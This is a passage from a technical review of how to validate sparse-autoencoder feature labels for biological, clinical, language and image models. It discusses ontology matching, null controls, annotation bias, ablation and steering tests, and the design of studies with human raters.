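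The intensive-care SAE uses a looser form of guidance. To keep each feature within one of their ten groups of variables, Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for mixing groups:

penalty = 1 − (largest share of a feature's weight that falls in one group), averaged over features

A feature with 60% of its weight on creatinine, in the renal group, and 40% on heart rate, in the cardiovascular group, would have a penalty of 0.4. Without the groups and the limits on when a feature can be active, the study's measure of how well features stay within one group fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, while the features explained the model's predictions about as well. The neat division by organ system therefore comes largely from the training and is not evidence that the network itself divides patients' data that way. The penalty could also discourage features for conditions such as sepsis, which can affect the lungs,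 kidneys and circulation together. The groups shaped the features but not the labels, which are free text.

### Why the same vocabulary cannot validate the features

If researchers train a feature to reproduce a set of tags, a good match to those tags mainly shows that the training worked. Testing on proteins left out of training rules out memorisation, but it does not correct for errors found throughout the database.

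Suppose 60 proteins in a test set bind iron, but curators have tagged only the 40 that belong to a well-studied family, and the training data have the same gap. The trained feature learns to detect the family and fires on exactly those 40. Its F1 is 1 when measured against the database, but laboratory tests of all the proteins would give a recall of 40/60 and an F1 of 0.8. The label "iron ion binding" is too broad for what the feature detects, and no test against the same database could reveal this.

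A second problem remains even if every tag is correct. A network's internal state contains so much information that training can often build a detector for a concept from scattered traces of that concept. The detector therefore shows that the concept can be predicted from the state, but not that the network had a distinct feature for it or uses one.

Evidence from outside the vocabulary is more useful. Gene Ontology tags apply to whole proteins, but in one of ProtSAE's examples, the feature for iron binding is most active in the part of a receptor that helps take up iron. If no tag specified that location, this gives the label some independent support, though the researchers chose the example. Liu and colleagues also hid half the residues in sequences related to seven concepts, increased the matching feature and used ESM-2 to fill in the gaps. The resulting proteins had predicted structures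 closer to those of natural proteins with the concept. This is evidence that the features influence the model's output. It would be stronger evidence for the specific labels if increasing unrelated features had less effect.

### Do features form the hierarchies that ontologies assume?

A general feature may not fire when a more specific one does, as in the earlier example of mathematics and algebra. This problem, known as absorption, means that features may not follow an ontology's hierarchy, in which cardiogenic shock is a kind of shock. If a feature for shock does not fire on cardiogenic shock, its correct label is "shock other than cardiogenic shock" rather than the ontology term "shock".

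Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six SAE designs on image models. For most designs, they built a hierarchy by linking a specific feature to a more general one that was usually active at the same time. A standard SAE's features formed sensible groups, but only about a third of the features had a place in the hierarchy. Most designs produced mainly two levels, far fewer than a medical ontology has. Absorption was common, including a milder form in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens.

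Forcing features into an ontology-like hierarchy did not solve the problem. One design sets in advance which features are parents and which are children, and these fired together as intended. But the children were often no more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning.

Even the more sensible groups can differ from the "is a" links in an ontology. In one hierarchy, a feature for chickens had children for roosters, hens and eggs, but an egg is not a kind of chicken. Another feature, which could be labeled "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, where the word "pool" links these meanings. No sound ontology would have a term that covers all three, so assigning this feature an ontology term would produce a wrong label. All of these results come from images, and hierarchies in medical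 or protein models could look different.

In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) turned classes from 16 ontologies about academic conferences into short descriptions, fed these to the language model Gemma 2 and recorded which SAE features fired. Classes that mean the same thing in two ontologies should activate similar features. For English descriptions, the correlation between feature similarity and a reference list of matching classes was only 0.09 to 0.18. It rose to 0.20 to 0.39 when they kept only features that also fired on a French or Chinese translation. For the class "Author", the three features shared by the English and Chinese descriptions had automatic labels about the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter "N". Either the labels are wrong or these features have little to do with authors.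 The descriptions were also stilted and machine-assembled, which may have made the match look worse than it would for ordinary text.

### Does grounding make labels more reliable?

The clearest benefit should be consistent wording, but this depends on the ontology. In the Wikipedia hierarchy, synonyms can be separate classes, so the reasoner used "tap" in a label for one neuron and "faucet" for another, and offered both "road and car" and "road and automobile" for a third. GPT-4's labels were no more consistent, and included "Kitchen", "Kitchen Scene" and "Kitchen Scenario". A curated terminology such as SNOMED CT gives synonyms a single identifier, which would remove most of this variation.

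There is little evidence that grounding makes labels correct more often. The only direct comparison here is between the reasoner and GPT-4, and which one does better depends on whether we count labels or neurons. A fixed vocabulary stops an explainer from inventing terms and makes a label easier to test against its parents and siblings, but the explainer can still choose the wrong term. "Cardiogenic shock", the disputed label from the intensive-care model, is already a valid SNOMED CT term. The clumsier "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia" is closer to the measurements but probably has no single SNOMED CT equivalent, so a rule that allowed only standard terms could have led the explainer to a less accurate label.

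As for intelligibility, the crowd workers found the reasoner's concepts less convincing than GPT-4's. This is evidence against this particular reasoner and hierarchy, which often produced odd pairs such as "footboard, chain", but it gives little evidence of how convincing clinicians would find standard clinical terms.

None of these studies asked domain experts to compare grounded and free-text labels for the same features. The crowd workers judged everyday scenes, and the four clinicians who rated the intensive-care labels saw only free text. In a direct comparison, one explainer would label each feature twice from the same examples, once freely and once using only ontology terms, and specialists would judge both labels against new cases.

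## Testing ontology matches against chance, missing entries and interventions

A Gene Ontology match that is still significant after correction for multiple testing can be misleading. The test may have been too easy to pass, the genes may just be well studied, or the annotations may come from the same sequence patterns that the model learned. A correct label can also fail to match because curators haven't yet recorded what the feature detects. Researchers can check for most of these problems using activations and annotations they already have, but they have to intervene on a feature to learn what it does inside the network.

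### Null controls that are hard to reject

The obvious check is to put meaningless features through the same procedure and count how many get a label. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this with four SAEs trained on Pythia language models. It labeled each feature with the next token most over-represented where the feature fired, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. It used four null features for each SAE: a random direction in the network's internal state, the direction of the most enriched feature with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and the feature that fired least often. All 16 null features failed this enrichment test.

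None of the 16 came close to passing. Their enrichment was at most 1.2, even for the noisy copies of features that had scored 137 to 187. According to the study itself, "this suite tests little".

A harder null keeps everything about the real case except its meaning. In single-cell models, the most important property to keep is co-expression, the tendency of certain genes to be switched on in the same cells. Co-expressed genes often work together, so a feature that merely tracks such a group will usually match some term. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, tested 141 hypotheses about how single-cell models arrange genes internally against a range of controls. The weakest control shuffles the model's numbers between genes. A stricter one shuffles the database's links between genes, but only among pairs that are about equally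 co-expressed. About 27 hypotheses held up against their main control, and fewer than 15 met the strictest standard, which requires a result to beat every type of control at once. For enrichment, a comparable control would replace a feature's 20 top genes with 20 others that are similarly expressed and co-expressed, then search all the terms again.

SAE features can also be compared with the results of simpler methods. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a project blog about a different single-cell model, reports enriched Gene Ontology terms for 64% of SAE features and about 34% of the model's neurons. But independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, gave terms almost exactly as specific as the SAE's. The matches are therefore evidence that the model's internal state contains biological information, but they give little reason to think that the SAE, rather than another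 method, has found the right units.

Rare concepts cause a separate problem. Suppose a token occurs m times in N positions, and a feature fires F times and catches every occurrence. Its enrichment is

(m / F) / (m / N) = N / F

This doesn't depend on m, so a feature that seldom fires can get a very high score from a token that occurs three times. In an early version of the Pythia study, the 12 "most selective" features had labels based on tokens that occurred 3 to 29 times. The final version required at least 60 occurrences.

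### Well-studied genes collect more annotations

Biologists have studied some genes far more than others. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) found that 16% of human protein-coding genes held 58% of the annotations in 2015, while a third of the genes had none. These figures exclude cellular-location annotations and those that software assigned without a curator's judgment. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* reports that the growth factor gene *TGFB1* has more than 1,000 terms, while *C6orf62* has two.

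The inequality has also grown. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured it with the Gini coefficient,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the number of annotations for gene i and n is the number of genes with at least one. G is 0 if every gene has the same number and close to 1 if a single gene has nearly all of them. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, it rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. Haynes and colleagues blame a loop in which researchers run an enrichment analysis, follow up the genes that already have annotations, and publish results that add more. Reactome had a coefficient of 0.33, so switching databases doesn't remove the bias.

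Uneven annotation can make a chance match look impressive. In the earlier enrichment example, 200 of 20,000 genes carried a term, and the chance of finding four or more of them among a feature's top 20 genes was about 0.00004. Suppose that 150 of the 200 are among the 3,200 best-annotated genes, and that the feature's top 20 all come from this group, perhaps because such genes are strongly expressed in the cells studied. The chance of four or more matches is then just over 1%, about 300 times as high.

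To test for this, researchers can draw thousands of random lists whose genes have about as many annotations as the feature's top genes, and record the best-matching term for each list. The feature's label should match its top genes better than nearly all of these terms match their lists. The test is conservative. Some genes have many annotations because they take part in many processes, and matching on annotation count can hide a real connection to one of those processes.

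### Annotations inferred from related sequences

For a protein model, part of the Gene Ontology isn't independent evidence. Feuermann, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, assigned functions to about 82% of human protein-coding genes by combining experiments on related genes. Curators use a gene family's evolutionary tree to infer where a function arose or was lost, then assign the function to the living descendants that inherited it. For example, the human gene *ATG7* gets "Atg8 activating enzyme activity" from experiments in mice and yeast. Experiments alone cover 68% of human genes, according to Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*.

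A protein language model also learns which sequences resemble one another. A feature that detects relatives of *ATG7* tends to match the terms that curators have transferred among those relatives, even if it responds to a part of the sequence unrelated to the enzyme's activity. The match is good evidence that the feature detects a protein family, but much weaker evidence that it detects a function.

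Evidence codes help to separate the two. The Gene Ontology marks annotations inferred from a family tree as IBA and those assigned by software as IEA. Researchers can drop both and rescore the feature on experimental annotations alone. The most informative proteins to test are relatives with different functions. *ATG7* belongs to a family with ten human members that activate different small proteins, and one of them, *UBA5*, is specific for UFM1. If *ATG7*'s label is correct for a feature, that feature should not fire on *UBA5*.

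Dropping the inferred annotations leaves only the experimental ones, which are fewer and not always precise. *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function* found that large-scale experiments tend to supply general terms from a small set. Feuermann and colleagues show that their expert-reviewed set of inferred annotations improves ordinary enrichment analysis. That set is also a reasonable choice for models such as Geneformer, which receive gene identities and activity levels instead of sequences.

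### Changes between releases of the ontology

Tomczak and colleagues also ran the same gene lists from 104 disease analyses through different releases of the Gene Ontology. They used IoU to measure the overlap between two sets of enriched terms. When they kept the annotations fixed and used the 2004 ontology, the median overlap with the 2015 results was 0.27. When they kept the ontology fixed and used annotations from before 2010, the median was at most 0.1.

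One of their lists contains 967 genes whose activity changes in influenza. It should match the term "response to interferon-gamma", a reaction biologists had known about since 1981. But the term did not exist until 2008, and in 2011 still only 15 genes were annotated with it, two of them on the list. The match became significant with the 2012 release, when 87 genes had the term, although the influenza data had not changed.

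Between November 2022 and July 2025, the ontology's editors added 768 terms and removed 4,173, about a tenth of the total. One of the removed terms is "histone H2A acetylation", which the editors now treat as a molecular activity instead of a process. If the match were rerun on a newer release, a feature with that label would lose it even though it still fires on the same genes. Aleksander and colleagues ask authors to always cite the release they used. Repeating the match on a second release would show which labels depend on the version, as long as a term and its official replacement count as the same label.

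### Missing entries

Precision and F1 count every untagged protein as a mistake, but an untagged protein may still have the function, which *Phylogenetic Profiling* calls the open world assumption. Even the 2025 version of the reviewed human set covers only 84% of protein-coding genes, and only 47% have an entry for each of molecular function, process and location.

Suppose a feature fires on 50 proteins and 30 of them have the tag, which gives a precision of 0.6. A biologist picks ten of the 20 untagged proteins at random, looks for experimental evidence and finds that eight have the function. The best estimate of precision then rises to (30 + 0.8 × 20) / 50 = 0.92.

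Archived releases allow an easier check. Researchers can match features against a release from several years ago and count how many of the apparent mistakes (proteins that activate a feature but lack its tag) have since gained the tag from an experiment. They should compare the result with that for untagged proteins that are equally well studied but don't activate the feature, because well-studied proteins gain most of the new tags.

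Missing entries also make it hard to judge features that match nothing. In Kendiukhov's atlas of Geneformer and scGPT, 41 to 55% of the Geneformer features in a given layer have no annotation. Between 95 and 98.5% of these belong to groups of features that fire together and include annotated ones. Kendiukhov warns that this is only weak evidence that they represent related biology, because each layer has just 6 to 12 such groups, which together contain at least 96% of all features. Almost any feature would therefore share a group with an annotated one. Kendiukhov considers most unannotated features probably not noise, but does not claim that they are biologically meaningful.

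### What gene perturbations revealed about Geneformer

Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer's 82,525 live features (those that fired at least once on a test sample) reflect how genes control one another, as the 52.4% annotation rate might suggest. The test used data from CRISPRi, a technique that turns down a chosen gene, for 100 genes with 20 cells each. Of these genes, 48 encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If the features reflect this control, turning down a transcription factor should change features whose top genes include its known targets.

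Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, but the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. All the cells used to train the SAE came from one leukaemia cell line, so Kendiukhov trained another SAE on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. With that SAE, the changes matched for 5 of the 48. None of the five were among the original three, so the increase looks more like chance variation than improvement.

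Kendiukhov explains this by saying that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together and which pathways they belong to, but little about which gene controls which. Its features respond to changes in the cell's overall state. The atlas attributes the limitation to Geneformer rather than the SAE, which is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The second SAE had different training data but the same design and size. TRRUST, the source of the known targets, records only a fraction of real regulation, and on average fewer than three features responded to each perturbation, so there was little to match. Shuffling the target lists among the transcription factors would show how many of the 48 pass by chance.

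The result is evidence against treating a TRRUST match as a sign that a feature represents a transcription factor's control over its targets. It casts little doubt on labels such as "mitosis", since a feature can track genes involved in cell division without representing what controls them.

### Removing a feature to test its label

Kendiukhov also removed 50 richly annotated Geneformer features one at a time and compared the effect on genes covered by the feature's annotation with the effect on other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and the highest was 114.5, but high ratios can be inflated when the effect on other genes is close to zero. The ratio also ignores direction. Two of the features have the same label, "Mitotic Spindle Microtubules", but removing one raised the model's output for the annotated genes and removing the other lowered it. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which indicates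 no specificity, though that test had to replace the real expression levels with a constant.

The Pythia study had the same trouble with ratios, including one feature that scored 1,644, and switched to a standardised difference:

S = (ΔL_concept − ΔL_other) / SE

ΔL is the increase in the model's prediction error after ablation, calculated separately for positions where the labeled token comes next (ΔL_concept) and for all other positions. S is the difference between these two increases divided by its standard error, SE. The label has support if S is above 1.96 and ΔL_concept is positive. For example, if ablation raises the error by 0.30 on the concept and 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, S is 2.5 and the label has support.

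*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applied this to the 150 most enriched features of each SAE, using text that was not used to choose the labels. It could test 405 of the 600 features, each against three controls from the same SAE that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels. Ablation supported the label for 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the controls. Enrichment is therefore informative about what a feature does, but more than half of the enriched features tested had labels that ablation did not support.

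Most of the untestable features had labels too rare in the new text. Of these 191 features, 118 shared a single token, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the test text. Counting all 191 as failures would lower the 45% to 31%. A feature that responds to one hospital's abbreviation could cause the same problem in clinical notes.

### What a failed ablation does not prove

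A label can fail the ablation test because the test has too little data, so a failure doesn't prove that the label is wrong or that the feature has no effect. In the worked example, a standard error of 0.20 would lower S to 1.25, and the label would fail even though the estimated effect stayed the same.

To measure how much the test misses, the Pythia study also removed directions chosen for their strong influence on the labeled token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, while it supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the controls. Low sensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures in that model, though a feature with a weak effect is harder to detect than a direction chosen for a strong one. In the larger model, removing the chosen directions often harmed other predictions more than predictions of the labeled token, so the check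 could not establish how sensitive the test was.

The feature may also affect the output in a way that ablation doesn't reveal. When the study switched features on where they were normally inactive, the results supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The switching-on test had no matched controls, so some of its passes may reflect general disruption.

Finally, other features can compensate for a suppressed one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features of the language model Qwen3-1.7B, all related to philosophical or introspective language. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three together replaced some of the content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 outputs, while keeping the layout. No such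 codes appeared in 360 outputs with other sets of three features suppressed by the same amount. Testing the features only one at a time would have suggested that none of the three mattered for these tasks.

### A label that names when a feature fires but not what it does

Steering changes a feature's strength instead of just removing it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add a multiple c of the feature's direction w to the network's internal state h:

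h′ = h + c·w

A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c suppresses it. The label of one Gemma 2 2B feature correctly describes when the feature fires but only part of what it does. The label is about AI self-disclaimers because the feature's strongest examples contain statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". If the feature only produced disclaimers, suppressing it should remove them and leave the answers otherwise much the same. At c = −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%. The answers remained fluent, but all of them now used "we" for the speaker, up from 6%.

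This is the only clean case in the study. A similar Qwen feature replaced disclaimers with musings about contemplation, but only 12 of 96 answers at that setting were free of heavy repetition. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch, partly because Qwen's text broke down at the strengths needed to change its style. We therefore can't tell from this study how common such labels are. Steering tests also need a good fluency check, because the usual detectors, which look for loops and very short answers, did not flag text in this study that had about a third of its normal variety of words.

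### Changing one attribute of the input

Researchers can also edit the network's input instead of the network. A feature labeled "spotted breast" might respond to a species of bird that usually has one, or to its habitat. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) introduces two sets of image pairs to separate these possibilities. In synCUB, an image-editing model changes one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, but keeps the pose and background. In synCOCO, it removes one kind of object from a scene. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by eye.

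They first match features to attributes on ordinary annotated photographs, allowing several features per attribute. Then they test whether the matched features respond to the edit:

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the share of pairs in which the features for the added attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Δ_rem is the same difference for the removed attribute, and the score is Δ_add − Δ_rem. For example, if the features for the added attribute switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 10%, Δ_add is 0.30. If those for the removed attribute switch on in 5% and off in 30%, Δ_rem is −0.25, and the score is 0.30 − (−0.25) = 0.55. A perfect score is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

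SAEs that matched the annotations better did not always respond better to edits. For one common SAE design, matches to the bird annotations improved as the SAEs grew to about 2,000 features, but TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On synCOCO, the two measures were either almost uncorrelated or negatively correlated across SAEs, depending on the matching method. Some features that match an attribute well in photographs probably respond to things that usually accompany it. Klotz and colleagues note that their score still depends on the annotations, because poor annotations lead to testing the wrong features.

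Edits of this kind test the claim about when a feature fires, while ablation and steering test the claim about its role in the network. Such edits would suit the intensive-care model's acidosis feature, which also gives weight to insulin. Researchers could copy real records, change only the insulin doses and see whether the feature still fires. A clinician would have to check that the edited records are medically plausible, since a network's response to an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it responds to real ones.

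### The order in which to run the tests

It makes sense to start with the cheap tests, which can remove many labels before anyone edits inputs or intervenes on the network.

1. Record the release of the ontology, the background genes and the evidence codes, and set aside data for the later tests.
2. Run null features and matched random gene lists through the whole procedure. If many of them get labels, tighten the threshold before looking at any individual label.
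3. Repeat the match on a second release and, for protein models, on experimental annotations alone. Labels that disappear may still be right, but they need other evidence.
4. Have a specialist check a sample of the apparent mistakes for missing entries. This should come before rejecting labels for low precision.
5. Edit the attribute named in the label while holding the rest of the input fixed, and then edit whatever usually accompanies it.
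6. If anyone will use the label to explain the model's output, ablate and steer the feature, with matched features as negative controls and directions of known effect as positive ones. If ablation fails, try switching the feature on, and suppress it together with related features, before concluding that it has no such role.

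## Designing a study with human raters

Many of the checks described so far end with a specialist looking at examples. The conclusions her answers can support depend on the question she is asked, which features and inputs are sampled, and what she knows about a label when she judges it.

### What to ask the raters

Different tasks test different claims about a label.

| Task | Example question | Claim it tests |
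|---|---|---|
| Rating | How accurate is "cardiogenic shock" for these ten stays? | Domain |
| Prediction | Given the label, on which of these new stays will the feature fire? | Firing, and partly domain if the rater is a specialist |
| Choice | Which fits better, "cardiogenic shock" or "septic shock"? | Domain or firing, depending on the options |
| Unaided naming | What do these stays have in common? | Domain |
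| Comparing outputs | Which of these two predictions did the model make without the feature? | Role |

Rating is the quickest method. Four clinicians rated 30 intensive-care labels for Yeo and colleagues on a scale from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("accurate and clinically meaningful"). A specialist can mark a label down for misusing a term, but she can't tell from a feature's top examples what else the label would cover. Ratings are also easy to sway. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated an answer's plausibility differently when they saw it with a language model's argument for or against it than when they saw it alone. It's therefore safer to show raters the label without the explainer's reasons for it.

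Using a label to predict whether a feature is active on a text takes longer than rating the label directly, but it depends less on the rater's taste. In *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about 30 features of a language model. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between the human and model scores was 0.74. If the features were inactive on most of the texts, high agreement would be less impressive, because the people and the model would both mostly answer no. A specialist making the predictions applies the label as her field uses it, so a label that confuses sepsis with bacteremia should score badly.

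*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lists choosing the better of two explanations as a basic test of quality. The better one can still be wrong, so raters need a "neither" option. In unaided naming, raters write their own label from the examples, as the radiologists did when they recognised the distended bowel that *Glyph*'s explainer had missed. This takes the most expert time, and somebody then has to decide whether "low cardiac output" and "cardiogenic shock" count as the same answer.

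Another task uses no label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the researchers themselves served as raters. They read four general texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and tried to find the intruder. They were right 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. About one feature in seven scored below 30%. If specialists can't find the intruder, the feature may have no pattern for a label to describe, and asking them to rate its label would waste their time. With clinical notes, a layperson might fail only for lack of medical knowledge.

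A claim about a feature's role in the model needs a separate rating task. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated the plausibility of 40 accounts of what features do in a language model, but a plausible account can be false. Raters would test the claim more directly by using the label to identify which of two outputs came from a model with the feature removed.

One study can combine several tasks. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) recruited 42 people for an intruder test and ratings, and 24 for a prediction task. Three people answered each question.

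### Which features and inputs to show

Features that researchers pick as illustrations usually have better labels than most, so an estimate of overall accuracy needs a random sample. Stratifying the sample ensures that it includes uncommon kinds of features. *From Input to Output* drew its 40 features from different layers and from low, middle and high automatic scores. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares three SAEs, took 25 features from each and matched them on how often they fire. Without this matching, one SAE could have looked better only because its sample contained more easy-to-read features. A study that deliberately includes extra low-scoring labels has to weight each group by its true size before reporting an average.

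The inputs should cover the feature's whole activation range and include closely related texts that don't activate it, such as notes about other cardiovascular diseases for the embolism feature. Paulo and Belrose drew all four activating texts in each question from the same tenth of the activation range, so they could see how accuracy fell as activations weakened.

### Blinding, decoys and what the raters know

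Raters shouldn't know a label's automatic score, which system wrote it, or what the other raters answered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* gave its 75 features anonymous codes and hid which SAE each came from. Its judges were language models, but the same precaution works for people. People also remember what they were asked earlier, so Paulo and Belrose shuffled the questions to keep examples of the same feature apart.

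Seeing the machine's label can influence a rater. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model swayed crowd workers on a subjective task, and left open whether experts would be swayed less. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of clues to a speaker's identity in text, annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own. A specialist could likewise label the feature herself before seeing and rating the machine's label. This takes little extra time because she has to study the examples anyway.

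Decoys are labels that the researchers know to be wrong, mixed in with the real ones. They show how lenient the raters are. Suppose specialists accept 27 of 30 real labels and 12 of 30 decoys. If they accept every correct label, and accept wrong ones as often as decoys, the share x of real labels that are correct satisfies

x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.9

so x is 0.83, not 0.90. This assumes that the decoys are as tempting as the explainer's real mistakes, so neighbouring ontology terms such as "septic shock" make better decoys than labels borrowed from random features.

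Decoys also make automatic scores easier to interpret. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* randomly swapped labels among 300 neurons. Under the five conditions it reports, the mismatched labels had an F1 between 0 and 0.69, and the real ones between 0.56 and 0.73. Since another neuron's label can reach 0.69, that score alone is weak evidence that a label fits its neuron.

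Researchers also have to decide whether raters see only what the explainer saw, as the intensive-care clinicians did. This is the fair way to judge whether the explainer's label fits its evidence, but it can't reveal whether the evidence was misleading. If a high odds ratio for death led the explainer to choose a more serious label, it could have influenced the clinicians in the same way. A study can test both by collecting one rating based on the explainer's evidence and a second after the rater has seen the full record, leaving the odds ratio out of both.

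### Choosing inputs by importance

The most detailed work on the cost of such studies concerns neurons in image models. Most crowdsourced studies check a label only against the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which leaves out its weaker activations and any other images that fit the label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the correlation between a neuron's activation and the concept's presence across all images.

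The raters, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw a label and 15 images, and ticked the images that contained, for example, a ground beetle. They did not see the neuron. Each rating of an image cost $0.004, so three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in the test set would cost $600 for a single label.

A random sample is cheaper but tends to miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none. Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and corrects for this afterward. Let ā and c̄ be the activations and concept labels after subtracting their means and dividing by their standard deviations. The correlation is the average of āᵢc̄ᵢ over all inputs, so inputs for which this product is large matter most. Nobody knows c̄ before the raters answer, so a guess ĉ takes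 its place. It comes from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase. The chance of drawing input i is then

qᵢ ∝ |āᵢ · ĉᵢ + ε|

where ε is a small constant (0.001) meant to leave every image some chance of selection. After the raters have labeled n images, the estimate is

ρ = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ / qᵢ) · āᵢ · c̄ᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance of drawing the input under uniform sampling. An image drawn at 20 times the uniform rate counts for one twentieth as much, which cancels the oversampling.

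Suppose a feature either fires or doesn't, and that both the feature and the concept occur on 1% of inputs. The product is about 99 where the feature fires and SigLIP finds the concept, about 1 in absolute value where only one of these is true, and 0.01 where neither is. Ignoring ε, an input where both are true is therefore about 100 times as likely to be drawn as an input where only one is, and nearly 10,000 times as likely as an input where neither is. Sampling this way reached the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth as many images.

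### Combining ratings that contain mistakes

Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often raters were wrong by having nine people rate each of 300 images for five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and comparing the answers with the dataset's own labels. The error rate was 13%.

Raters' false positives badly distort the results when the concept is rare. Suppose the concept appears in 10 of 1,000 inputs. A rater marks about 9 of those 10, but also wrongly marks 13% of the other 990, which is about 129. Only about 9 of the 138 marked inputs then contain the concept, so even a perfect label would seem to correlate poorly with its feature.

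Several ratings of the same input can be combined with Bayes' rule. If k of m raters say yes, each errs independently at rate η, and the concept had probability π beforehand, then

P(present | ratings) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

With π = 0.01 and η = 0.13, two raters who both say yes give

0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31

A majority vote would record the concept as present, although there is only a 31% chance that it is. A third yes vote would raise that chance to 75%.

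The prior π can be the same for every input or set to SigLIP's estimate for that image. With SigLIP's estimates, the study needed about a fifth as many ratings as with the other methods. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote, so most of the reduction came from SigLIP's estimates rather than from the method of combining ratings.

Collecting two ratings for each of 90 images costs $0.72 per label, down from $600. This saving is much larger than the 150-fold saving implied by 30 × 5, because the $600 covers labels on every image, while the $0.72 covers an estimate with an expected error of about 12%.

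The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), revised most of these figures after a larger check with ten neurons and 600 images for each.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Reduction in images | 30 times | 13 times |
| Reduction in ratings per image | 5 times | 3 times |
| Images and raters per label | 90 and 2 | 180 and 3 |
| Cost per label | $0.72 | $2.16 |
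| Expected error with SigLIP's prior | 12% | 20% |

The later figures are the better guide for planning. At an error rate of 23%, two yes answers in the example above mean only a 10% chance that the concept is present.

The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, but it was only about 0.2. Methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones, apparently because they describe only the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific.

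The choice of prior affected these results considerably. In one network, the average correlation for Linear Explanations was 0.10 with the uniform prior and 0.25 with SigLIP's, according to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*. Its lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, was not statistically significant with the uniform prior (p = 0.43) but was with SigLIP's (p = 0.004). The winning version of Linear Explanations had used a SigLIP model to choose its labels, so a prior from the same model family may have favoured it. It still came first under every way of combining the ratings. For medical labels, it would be wise to take the prior from a model unrelated to the explainer and to report results with a uniform prior as well.

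### When the raters are scarce specialists

Bayes' rule can correct for raters' careless mistakes, which are mostly independent, but not for a misunderstanding they share. If two raters always make the same mistakes, a second yes adds no information, and the 31% in the example falls to the 6% that a single yes gives. Raters were told to look up unfamiliar terms with an image search, which works for "ground beetle", but nobody would learn to recognise cardiogenic shock that way. Oikarinen and colleagues say that labels in a specific domain may need expert raters, and that crowds might favour simple descriptions.

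If a specialist errs on 3% of inputs, two yes answers raise the probability that a concept is present from a prior of 1% to 91%. But a rating that costs $0.004 from a crowd worker may cost several dollars from a cardiologist, so choosing which inputs to rate matters even more.

Importance sampling helps less if the guide model is poor at recognising the field's concepts. In the supplement's simulations with 180 images, sampling guided by SigLIP cut the average error from 0.68 to 0.09 for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For those it recognised little better than chance, the error was still 0.27. Researchers without a good guide can sample by activation alone, drawing inputs in proportion to ā². This did worse than a good guide but much better than uniform sampling. Drawing 20% of the sample uniformly, as in the published version, ensures that no input gets a weight above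 five.

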